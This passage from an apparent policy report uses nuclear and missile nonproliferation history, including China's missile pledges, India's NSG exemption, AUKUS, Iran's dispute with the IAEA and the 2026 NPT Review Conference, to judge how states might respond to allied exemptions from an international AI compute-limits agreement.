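| 1994 | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles inherently able to carry 500 kg for 300 km | An end to the 1993 sanctions | Chinese firms exported components and production technology instead |
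| 1998 | Not to export anything that could help India or Pakistan build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles | Clinton said publicly, in China, that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence | Help for Pakistan's missile programmes increased within months |
| 2000 | Not to help any country develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and to publish export controls | A waiver of sanctions for past exports to Iran and Pakistan | Further shipments to Pakistan, and new American sanctions in September 2001 |

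The word "inherently" in the 1994 promise closed the loophole that China had used for the M-11, because a missile now counted if it could meet the threshold with any combination of range and payload. In 1995 Chinese officials found another loophole, saying for the first time that their promise did not cover the annex to the guidelines, which lists the controlled equipment and materials. When Washington complained about help for Pakistan after the 1998 promise, some Chinese officials replied that the missiles were not nuclear-capable. In 2001 they argued that the latest promise did not apply to contracts signed before it.

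Washington never cancelled the F-16 sale, and its annual military sales to Taiwan rose from $153 million in 1990 to more than $1.86 billion in 2000. China returned to cooperation without getting what it said it wanted. In 1994 the talks moved quickly only after Clinton stopped making China's trade status depend on its human rights record, a policy that Chinese leaders had seen as a threat to their rule. This suggests that China can tie its commitments to one American action and then accept a concession on a different issue.

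In 1997, during preparations for Jiang Zemin's visit to Washington, Clinton gave Jiang private assurances about Taiwan. In return, Beijing agreed to stop selling Iran anti-ship cruise missiles that the guidelines did not cover. In 1998 American negotiators offered not to sell Taiwan the most capable type of regional missile defence if China stopped all missile cooperation with Iran. China wanted a ban on every kind of missile defence cooperation with Taiwan, and the two sides gave up.

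US-Chinese relations collapsed in 1999, when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and Washington sped up its plans for missile defence. China froze arms control talks with the United States, and Chinese firms kept increasing their help to Pakistan. But Medeiros found no sign that China was wavering over the treaties it had joined, including the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. After the US Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests, China did not ratify it either, but it kept its promise not to test.

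New negotiations suffered more than existing treaties did. In January 1999 Chinese diplomats came to Washington well prepared to discuss a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, and said they were ready to begin formal talks that year. After the United States changed its missile defence policy, China insisted on negotiating about weapons in space at the same time. Washington refused, and the disarmament conference in Geneva deadlocked.

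According to Medeiros, China treated its nuclear treaty commitments and its missile pledge differently because Beijing had come to believe that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons served its interests, but never believed this about missiles. On that view, the legal form of an AI agreement would matter less than whether Chinese leaders thought the limits worthwhile for their own sake. If they valued the limits mainly as a restraint on the United States, as the attitudes of Chinese regulators in 2026 suggest, even a treaty might be as fragile as the missile pledge.

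### India's exemption and Pakistan's reactors

India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an association of exporting states that decides by consensus. Its rules forbid members to sell reactors to countries that do not put all their nuclear activities under international inspection. In September 2008, the group exempted India at the urging of the United States.

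China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and could have blocked its 2008 exemption for India by withholding consent, but chose not to. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs 2011) reports that Beijing told the other members it favoured the exemption on the principle of "non-discrimination". China probably used the term to allow for a similar exemption for Pakistan. Chinese spokespeople now use it about AI.

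Since 2004, Pakistan had wanted two more Chinese reactors at its Chashma site, Chashma-3 and Chashma-4. *The Breach* (Hibbs 2010) reports that China held off until American, French, Japanese and Russian companies were preparing to sell nuclear equipment to India. Pakistan secured China's help with two reactors in mid-October 2008, a few weeks after the US–India agreement was approved, according to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. Official confirmation took longer. In March 2010, Hibbs found the project on a display panel at a Beijing trade exhibition, where a subsidiary of China's state nuclear company had listed its work through 2015.

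China justified selling the reactors to Pakistan by citing an older agreement between the two countries, which it said put the sale outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. It did not officially claim that the group's exemption for India entitled it to make the sale. World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* traces the claim about the older agreement to a 1985 accord, whereas NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats, refers to a 2003 agreement. Both dates are before China joined the group.

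The claim was weak. People present in 2004 told Hibbs that China had listed its supply commitments and said it did not intend to sell Pakistan any power reactors beyond Chashma-1 and Chashma-2. The Centre for Air Power Studies' *Sino Pak Nexus and India's Concerns* (2010), from an Indian think tank, quotes the US State Department as saying the new reactors appeared to "extend beyond co-operation that was grandfathered" when China joined. When other members asked for an explanation at their 2010 meeting, Chinese officials gave only vague assurances that all exports would follow the rules. China never asked for an exemption like India's.

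Pakistan, not China, complained openly of unequal treatment. In 2011 Hibbs described Pakistan as still demanding the same nuclear trade rights as India. China's legal argument did not depend on India, so China could use it without admitting that it was breaking a rule in retaliation.

Hibbs thought in 2010 that China had a fair case for reciprocity. Washington had "started changing the rules", and China had gone along with the American request even though it could have blocked it, so Beijing could reasonably expect the United States to return the favour. Hibbs still saw harm in the sale. He thought the other suppliers should not expel China, but should insist on something useful in exchange, such as Chinese help in securing Pakistan's nuclear sites.

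Others rejected the comparison. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear "Deal"* (2010) argues that the American deal with India differs significantly from China's with Pakistan, and notes that the terms of the American deal were publicly debated. Washington also obtained the Nuclear Suppliers Group's consent for India, however much pressure it applied, while China went ahead without the group's consent.

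China had reasons of its own to sell the reactors, as it had with the M-11s. The Christian Science Monitor's *China-Pakistan deal raises fears of nuclear proliferation* reports that the deal was worth $2.4 billion and describes a decades-old partnership between two countries that regard India as a rival. By 2010 China accounted for 60 per cent of the world's reactors under construction, and its nuclear industry was looking for customers abroad. Hibbs describes India's nuclear agreement with Washington as part of a strategic realignment against Beijing, so China had a motive to strengthen Pakistan regardless of the suppliers' rules. Datta-Ray (2010) wrote in *China fails moral test in its deals with Pakistan* that the two countries had been negotiating in secret for three years, which would mean that they began before the exemption.

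China refused Pakistan's requests for four years and then agreed, which is the best evidence that the exemption mattered. It had commercial and strategic interests in agreeing throughout that period, but in 2008 acting on them became much less diplomatically damaging. Once Washington had obtained an exception for its own partner, it could hardly lead a campaign against one for China's partner. The Obama administration also wanted Chinese help with Iran sanctions, North Korea and the exchange rate, and it was leaning towards accepting the sale when Hibbs wrote in June 2010.

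China built both reactors, which were running by 2017, and remained in the group. When Washington backed full membership for India, China withheld its consent, arguing that members should belong to the NPT. Pakistan cited the exemption as a reason to block talks on fissile material.

### The arms control talks of 2024

In November 2023, American and Chinese officials met in Washington to discuss nuclear arms control. The following July, Beijing announced that it had put the next round of talks on hold. Spokesman Lin Jian blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan, which had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024). Lin said China would keep communicating about arms control, but only if the United States respected China's core interests.

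The linkage was as explicit as any from the 1990s. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2024* (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2024) shows that Lin had cited the same 1982 communiqué two days earlier to defend sanctions on six American arms companies and five executives. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages for Taiwan that Washington had announced since the November meeting. Together they were worth about $1 billion and consisted mainly of electronics, aircraft parts and drones. Congress had also provided $2 billion in military financing. The State Department replied that China's decision undermined strategic stability and made an arms race more likely.

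In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US*, Kulacki (2024), an East Asia specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubts that Taiwan fully explains the suspension. Kulacki points out that Lin also referred to other, unspecified American actions. Washington had labelled China a strategic competitor, restricted its access to technology and increased military activity near its borders. The November meeting had disappointed both sides, because the Americans learned nothing new about China's nuclear forces and the Chinese saw no sign that Washington would give up strategic competition.

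An unofficial meeting in Shanghai four months later went no better. A former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory led the Chinese team, and one long-standing participant told Kulacki's organisation that he had "lost heart". Kulacki thinks it highly likely that such opinions reached senior officials and influenced the decision.

The timing supports Kulacki. In August 2023 the Biden administration offered Taiwan military financing through a programme that normally serves sovereign states. Beijing would have had good reason to regard that as a greater provocation than spare parts, yet it attended the talks in November. Arms sales alone were therefore not enough to keep China away, and China cited them as its reason only after the talks had proved unrewarding. Within four months of suspending the talks, China also reached a separate understanding with Biden, at Lima, about human control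 of nuclear weapons.

### Submarines for Australia

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership that would give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Australia belongs to the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons. American and British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, which no nuclear-armed member of the treaty had ever supplied to a member without nuclear weapons to fuel submarines.

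The treaty does not forbid this. It bans nuclear explosives. The standard inspection agreement lets a state take nuclear material out of ordinary inspection while a military vessel uses it for propulsion, if the state makes an arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The three partners said that Australia would not enrich uranium and would receive sealed reactors that needed no refuelling.

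Within a day, the Chinese Foreign Ministry accused the United States and Britain of double standards. China later argued that the project violated the treaty's object and purpose, regardless of the details of the inspection rules. It got the subject onto the agenda of the agency's governing board and called for a special committee of all member states to examine it. In 2022, China proposed a critical resolution at the agency's general conference but withdrew it when it could not find enough support.

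China did not suspend any of its own obligations or threaten to leave the NPT. This restraint was easy, because leaving would have gained China nothing. The treaty already recognises it as one of the five states allowed to have nuclear weapons, and it has had nuclear-powered submarines for decades. The NPT also forbids Japan, South Korea and Australia from having nuclear weapons. China therefore had good reason to preserve a treaty that restrained them more than itself, and to accuse Washington of weakening it.

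### How the cases compare

| American action | What was at stake for China | China's response | Legal force of China's commitment | Cost of the response to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16s for Taiwan, 1992 | Its claim to Taiwan and the military balance there | Missile transfers, a threat to abandon its pledge, narrow readings of later promises | A political pledge | Sanctions on ten organisations for 14 months |
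| Nuclear exemption for India, 2008 | The balance in South Asia, reactor exports and equal treatment | Consent, then a similar sale to Pakistan | Voluntary guidelines | Foreign criticism, but no serious penalty |
| Submarines for Australia, 2021 | The naval balance in the Pacific | Protests and a campaign at the nuclear agency | A binding treaty | Diplomatic effort |
| Arms for Taiwan, 2024 | Its claim to Taiwan | Suspension of talks | None, since the talks were voluntary | Loss of a channel that had produced little |

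China responded most mildly when it was bound by a treaty. These four cases cannot establish that the law made the difference, because the treaty was also the commitment China had most to lose by abandoning. In them, China fairly consistently preferred responses that required little sacrifice. It suspended talks that were going badly, exported goods it already wanted to export and campaigned against submarines in a forum where it had little to lose by doing so. The 1992 missile transfers did China the most harm of the four choices, and even then it spent much of the following decade negotiating its way out of sanctions.

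China also preferred to reinterpret its commitments rather than renounce them. It said the M-11 was outside the guidelines, the annex did not count, and an old agreement covered the new reactors. China might respond to an allied exemption in the same way, by moving training runs or chips into a category it said the agreement did not cover while insisting that it was still in full compliance. Other governments would find this harder to answer than an open withdrawal, because they would first have to agree on what the text meant.

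China has openly linked its own commitments to American conduct only in the Taiwan cases. It may feel more strongly about Taiwan than about India's reactors or Australia's navy. If so, an exemption for data centres in the Gulf might bring little more than protests, unless Beijing thought the data centres threatened its security. But if Washington let Taiwan keep advanced chips that the agreement forbade to China, China would face an unequal rule on the subject over which it has been most willing to retaliate.

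Much of this evidence is also old. In the 1990s China wanted to launch American satellites, buy American computers and join the World Trade Organization, so Washington could win concessions by offering these things or threatening to withhold them. China is now much richer and makes more of its own technology. It might demand more in return for resuming compliance, although its need for foreign AI chips still gives the United States some leverage.

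### Where the India precedent fits and where it fails

India's exemption is the closest match to an allied exemption from AI limits. Washington wanted to exempt a country it was courting from a common rule, and it needed China's consent. China agreed, invoked non-discrimination and then helped one of its own partners get something similar. Under an AI agreement, Beijing might likewise respond to a large data centre in Abu Dhabi by helping to build one in Pakistan or Malaysia, perhaps under a contract it said predated the limits. AUKUS is closer in one respect, since Australia is a formal ally that used a gap in a binding treaty, but in that case China had no restriction it wanted to escape.

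The comparison fails first because the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts what China sells, whereas AI limits would restrict what China builds at home. Selling to Pakistan let China match the American exception completely and make money from it. A data centre in Pakistan would compensate China for one in Abu Dhabi only if Chinese laboratories could train models there. Otherwise, China would still be under limits that an American laboratory in the Gulf had escaped, and would still face pressure to exempt itself.

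Exempt compute might also let an American laboratory suddenly leave China far behind if the laboratory used enough of it, which power reactors in India could not do, even outside the usual rules. China would therefore have a stronger motive to respond than it had in 2008. But the consequences of a mistake would also be worse. A Chinese data centre beyond the limits could lead American companies, which have about nine times China's computing power, to abandon their own restraint, whereas two extra reactors at Chashma did not bring down the suppliers' rules. An agreement like Scher and colleagues' draft would also allow sanctions and even military strikes against forbidden AI development, which nobody contemplated over Chashma.

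Matching exemptions would take effect much faster with data centres than with reactors. Pakistani officials told Hibbs in 2011 that work on the foundations of Chashma-3 was beginning, and the reactor did not supply electricity until 2016. Washington and the other suppliers therefore had about five years to object, bargain or get used to it. One frontier data centre took around four months to build, so a Chinese partner could have the chips running before the members of an AI agreement had settled whether the contract predated the agreement.

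## How Iran and other states have used nuclear double standards

Unlike China, Iran and Pakistan have no privileged position under the NPT. Both have complained of double standards while refusing what other governments wanted from them, so their conduct is better evidence of whether a double standard causes defection or only excuses it.

### Two inequalities in the nuclear order

The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a bomb before 1 January 1967. China met that deadline by just over two years, but India did not test until 1974. In return for their status, the five recognised states promised to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, and critics say they have not kept that promise. The United States and Russia have had no agreed limits on their arsenals since their last treaty expired in 2026. This is the first time that has happened since 1972, according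 to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

The other inequality concerns Israel, which never joined the treaty. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, but outside analysts estimate it has about 90 warheads. In *Israel and the Bomb* (1998), the historian Avner Cohen describes a 1969 understanding between President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir, under which Washington stopped pressing Israel to join the treaty and Israel kept its weapons undeclared.

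The special status that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives five nuclear-armed states is like an exemption written into an AI agreement. Israel, which never joined the treaty, is more like a Gulf partner that stays outside the AI agreement, so critics can direct their complaint only at the governments that tolerate its position.

### Iran's complaints about unequal rules and about being attacked

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and must therefore let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all its nuclear material. In November 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, denied applying a double standard to Iran and Israel. He said that Iran had joined the treaty and Israel had not, and that treating them differently would be a double standard if both were members.

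Europa Press' *Teherán rechaza los argumentos del director del OIEA* (2026) reports that Esmaeil Baqaei, Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied by accusing Grossi of confusing legal status with impartiality. Baqaei said that staying outside the NPT should not protect Israel forever from demands that it join. He cited a 1995 resolution in which NPT members called on every state in the Middle East to join, and the 2000 Review Conference, which repeated the call for Israel specifically.

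Grossi was right about the law, since inspectors cannot enforce an obligation that a state never accepted. But Baqaei was complaining about the rules themselves, and Grossi had said he would like Israel to join. Similarly, an American official defending a huge data centre in a non-member Gulf state could correctly say that nobody had broken the agreement, but that would not satisfy anyone who thought the agreement should have covered the site.

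Iran's second complaint is that two nuclear-armed states bombed facilities that were under inspection. Israel and the United States struck them during a 12-day war in June 2025, and nuclear sites came under fire again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the loss of monitoring would reverse cause and effect. This complaint would be just as strong if Israel had joined the NPT and given up its weapons.

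Iranian officials and media often combine complaints about the attacks with complaints about Israel's nuclear weapons. Europa Press reports that Baqaei spoke of an unmistakable double standard when discussing the attacks. Grossi had used the word "condemn" about violence around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, but not about the American and Israeli bombing. Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, then used the same phrase in a headline about Israel's nuclear weapons (*‘Unmistakable double standard’*, 2026).

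Iran's demands are a better guide to its priorities than its slogans. In September 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said that a decision on leaving the NPT would depend on American behaviour. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that his conditions for ending the war included a halt to hostilities, the release of frozen Iranian assets and an end to the naval blockade, none of which concerned Israel's arsenal.

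### The end of inspections at the bombed sites

On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel's June strikes began, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions.

After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later allowed visits to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not to the bombed ones. It also stopped providing up-to-date reports on its nuclear material. The IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance again in June 2026. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China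 can veto any resolution. China has protected Iran in much the same way that it might one day accuse Washington of protecting an ally under AI limits.

By the agency's figures, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors should verify such material every month but have not been able to since June 2025, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports. Shortly before the strikes, Iran told the agency about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

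Iran has given varying reasons for not resuming full inspections. In September Najafi said that the damage made safe access "materially impossible". In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening new attacks. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that no technical obstacle remained, and accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran still says it will resume full inspections once conditions permit.

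This is obstruction in the terms used for AI limits, because Iran remains in the treaty and affirms its obligations but keeps inspectors away from the most important sites. The attacks gave Iran a reason for this that the unequal rules never had, since an inspector's report could help an enemy choose targets. This complicates Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which also relies on force as a last resort. The strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but they also left the agency without its knowledge of the uranium. After a strike on a data centre, a government could move the surviving chips and cite its own safety as a reason to keep inspectors out.

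### The withdrawal bill and Iran's membership

On 28 March 2026, a month into the second war, the Iranian legislator Malek Shariati introduced a bill to leave the NPT. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the bill would also repeal the law that implemented the 2015 nuclear deal and support new agreements on peaceful nuclear technology with partner countries. A spokesman for parliament's national security commission said that membership "has had no benefit for us". Another member of the commission called the strikes an "opportune moment" to reconsider Iran's international commitments, which suggests that he already wanted to do so before the strikes.

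Iranian media said the bill would go through with "triple urgency". But parliament had not met in person since the war began, and the Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, could veto it even if it passed. Legislators submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). They were still debating withdrawal in mid-November (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026)). By 23 November several bills were ready and awaiting a decision from the authorities, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО* (2026).

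Iran is still a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vesti's *Иран пока не решил, выходить ли из Договора о нераспространении ядерного оружия* (2026) reported that Baqaei said on 23 November that Iran had not decided to leave and remained committed to its obligations. Since withdrawal requires three months' notice, Iran could not lawfully leave before late February 2027. Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国* (2026) reported that Rezaei has warned that Iran may leave if attacks resume.

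If Iran does leave the treaty, it must cite an "extraordinary event" as the reason. The bombing will fit that description much better than Israel's arsenal, because by most accounts Israel already had nuclear weapons when Iran ratified the treaty.

### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and any final document requires consensus. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 but failed to agree on one (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

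The argument over Iran began on the first day of the conference, when the United States objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice presidents. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, had nominated Iran for the largely ceremonial post. For decades, the movement's statements to these conferences have made two demands about unequal rules: that the five recognised nuclear states disarm and that Israel join the treaty. In 2026 Iran and some other states added the complaint about attacks on inspected nuclear facilities.

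American diplomats insisted on keeping a sentence in the conference's final draft that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The sentence imposed no new obligation on Iran but singled it out. Iran rejected it and also protested that an earlier draft's condemnation of the American and Israeli strikes was no longer in the text. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward for adoption.

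This was the third failure in a row, and the causes differed:

- In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The proposal was aimed largely at Israel's arsenal.
- In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant.
- In 2026 the main obstacle was the quarrel between the United States and Iran.

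Only the 2015 failure came directly from the lenient treatment of Israel. In 2026 the complaint about being attacked did more of the damage.

The treaty's own division still caused plenty of resentment. The five recognised states disagreed about much else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The final text called for "constructive dialogue" from them, although the treaty already requires negotiations. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa said afterwards that they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-armed states. Several governments also criticised the stationing of American nuclear weapons in allied countries. Western European governments replied that the arrangement complied with the letter of the treaty, and a country hosting exempt American chips would probably make the same argument.

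China was among the five that weakened the disarmament language. Sun Xiaobo, the head of its Foreign Ministry's disarmament department, rejected an American proposal for multilateral nuclear talks as an attempt to shift the "special and primary responsibilities" of the country with the largest arsenal onto others. China could similarly argue that the United States should accept the strictest AI limits because it has a large lead in AI compute. Exempting US partners would instead loosen the limits on the American side.

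### Pakistan and the fissile material talks

Pakistan never joined the NPT, so it cannot violate that treaty. It has instead prevented negotiations on a new one, which would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. The negotiations would take place at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose 65 members decide by consensus. In May 2009, after a decade of deadlock, the members agreed on a programme of work that included the treaty. Pakistan joined that consensus, then objected to the arrangements for starting work, and from 2010 openly refused to let negotiations begin.

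Pakistani diplomats cited the nuclear exporters' 2008 exemption for India, objecting that it was unfair and that it could help India build more bombs. India was short of uranium, which it needed for both power stations and bombs. Importing fuel for its inspected power stations could let it save more of its own uranium for weapons. Pakistan feared that the proposed treaty would make India's advantage permanent, because it would have stopped future production of weapons material but left existing stocks alone.

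Exempt compute could have a similar indirect effect. If American companies moved the work of answering users' questions to exempt data centres in the Gulf, they could use more of their chips at home for whatever research the agreement still allowed. China might object even if nobody trained a forbidden model there, because the exemption would enlarge the American research effort.

The exemption cannot fully explain Pakistan's refusal, though. Pakistan agreed to the programme of work eight months after India got its exemption, and changed its mind later. It had argued since the 1990s that a treaty should deal with existing stocks. It was also expanding plutonium production at its Khushab complex, and a delay gave it time to make more material. India's exemption strengthened a motive Pakistan already had and gave it a respectable reason to act, much as it did for China when it sold reactors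 to Pakistan.

### Whether double standards cause noncompliance

A double standard that has lasted for more than half a century cannot by itself explain why a government changes course in a particular year. Israel had nuclear weapons throughout the period in which Iran's behaviour changed, and the changes followed other events. Iran began secret work on uranium enrichment in the 1980s, during its war with Iraq. It kept within the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal until mid-2019, then exceeded them one after another. President Trump had left the deal and begun to restore sanctions a year earlier. Iran shut inspectors out of its main sites after the bombing.

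Israel's arsenal could still have mattered as a threat. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has formally found six states in noncompliance with their inspection agreements: Iraq, Libya, Iran, Syria, Romania and North Korea. The first four were enemies of Israel. Each also had other enemies and other reasons to want a bomb, and six cases are too few to settle much. But the pattern fits fear of Israel's arsenal better than resentment of unequal rules. Brazil and Indonesia are bound by the same unequal treaty, and the board has never made such a finding against either.

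Most members share the grievance and comply anyway, so unequal rules alone are not enough to cause defection. The six are roughly 3 per cent of the about 185 states that the treaty bars from having nuclear weapons. Egypt has campaigned against Israel's special position for decades, and its diplomats walked out of an NPT meeting in protest in 2013, but it stayed in the treaty.

*Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf, 2012) examines whether disarmament by the nuclear-armed states would make others more willing to help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Supporters say that progress on disarmament would make the Non-Proliferation Treaty seem fairer and honour the bargain behind it. Sceptics answer that governments decide whether to build bombs mainly for security reasons, and that American allies might want their own if the American arsenal shrank too far. After weighing the arguments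 and existing evidence, Knopf concludes that the effect is probably real but modest. Unequal treatment may do more to discourage states from supporting tougher inspections or sanctions than to make them build weapons themselves. An allied exemption in an AI agreement might therefore first weaken third countries' help in policing the limits.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret widespread compliance. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally intend to keep their treaties, because governments negotiate agreements that suit their interests and following a settled rule takes less effort than recalculating the benefits every time. They attributed most failures to comply to vague wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that change takes. They recommended clarifying the rules and helping the offender, with punishment playing only a small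 part.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) replied that compliance is high largely because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. They called an agreement "deep" if it requires a large departure from what states would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the stronger the punishment must be to deter it. If Chile never wanted a bomb, its record under the NPT is therefore weak evidence about Iran's.

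AI limits would demand a lot of China, because Scher and colleagues' draft would forbid training runs as large as some that Chinese laboratories have already completed. The fact that most NPT members comply is therefore only modest reassurance. On Downs and colleagues' view, an exemption would matter mainly if it raised China's gain from cheating or weakened the expected punishment, for instance because Washington could no longer rally other governments behind sanctions. Chayes and Chayes' explanation fits a different danger, which is that if the agreement does not specify whose allowance covers an American company's chips in Abu Dhabi, both governments could sincerely believe that they were complying and the other was not.

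Fairness may also affect compliance directly. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. People who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to say that they obeyed the law, and their view of legitimacy depended heavily on whether they thought procedures were fair. Tyler studied individuals rather than governments, and relied on their own accounts of their behaviour. If his finding applies to governments at all, China would resent an exemption less when it had a real say in the decision, as it did over India's nuclear exemption in 2008.

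### When an accused state points at its accuser

A government can benefit from an excuse that played no part in its decision. Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin (2024) tested this with survey experiments on Americans in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*. Respondents read about American criticism of a foreign government, and some also read a reply in which that government pointed to American misconduct. The reply lowered both approval of the American position and support for punishing the other country. It was most effective when the American misconduct was similar and recent. It mattered little which country replied, and American rebuttals did little to reduce the effect.

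These experiments measured the opinions of one country's public shortly after people had read a short text, not whether a government dropped its sanctions. But they suggest that a reply is more effective when it cites conduct that is similar and recent. If China suspended AI inspections, it could meet both conditions by citing an uninspected American-run data centre in Abu Dhabi, while citing the invasion of Iraq would meet neither.

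Diplomats may be harder to move than survey respondents. In June 2025 Iran could point to Israel's arsenal, and by September 2026 it could also point to two rounds of bombing. Yet between those dates, votes against Iran on the agency's board rose from 19 to 23, and abstentions fell from 11 to eight. The comparison is rough because the board's membership and the resolutions differed. Still, most of the many governments that recognised Iran's grievance as genuine did not accept it as an excuse for keeping inspectors away from enough uranium for ten bombs.

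## How nonaligned states would judge the exemption

Many governments shared Iran's grievance but still voted against Iran. A similar group of governments would judge China if it suspended AI limits over an allied exemption. Much of that group would be nonaligned, meaning bound to neither Washington nor Beijing, although many nonaligned states have joined an American or Chinese AI initiative.

### Why their judgment matters to Beijing

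Nonaligned states would have little formal power over the dispute. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, only the United States and China could block decisions. China could also veto any sanctions resolution in the UN Security Council. Votes in larger bodies would mostly show whom other governments blamed. In one such body in 2022, China could not find enough support for its resolution on Australia's submarines.

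Nonaligned states' practical cooperation would matter more. If China stopped complying, Washington would want other countries to join sanctions and stop renting computing power to Chinese laboratories. Most of the foreign chips that Chinese companies reportedly rent are in South-East Asia, so Malaysia or Thailand could make defection less attractive by barring those companies from their data centres. A government that thought the United States had provoked China could refuse, or agree and then enforce the measures slowly.

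China also has a reputation to lose. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, put Chinese investments and contracts for digital infrastructure abroad since 2017 at over $22 billion across 106 countries. They argue that Beijing gains influence from its AI diplomacy even if much of it is for show. They want to persuade Washington to compete, so they have some reason to stress Chinese success. But China has clearly put effort into this diplomacy. It leads, with Zambia, a UN group of 80 countries and UN bodies on AI training and skills (Basu 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI*). If developing countries blamed Beijing for the collapse of AI limits, much of that work would be wasted.

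The opinion of nonaligned states would probably not stop China from defecting if its leaders expected an exempt site to produce superintelligence, but it could influence how China defected. Keeping inspectors out until an ally complied would be easier to justify to Indonesia or Brazil than a forbidden training run, which would endanger them too.

### Two initiatives with one common member

Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, had grown to 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. They include Israel, India and the Philippines. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the Commission joined on behalf of the EU in June. A separate, looser statement on AI opportunity has 35 signatories.

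China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. China and 29 other states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the signatories. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, and counts ten African and 12 Asian signatories. South Africa also signed, according to BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*.

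Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that followed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That makes 38 including China, the same number of founding members as in EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and was the first to do so.

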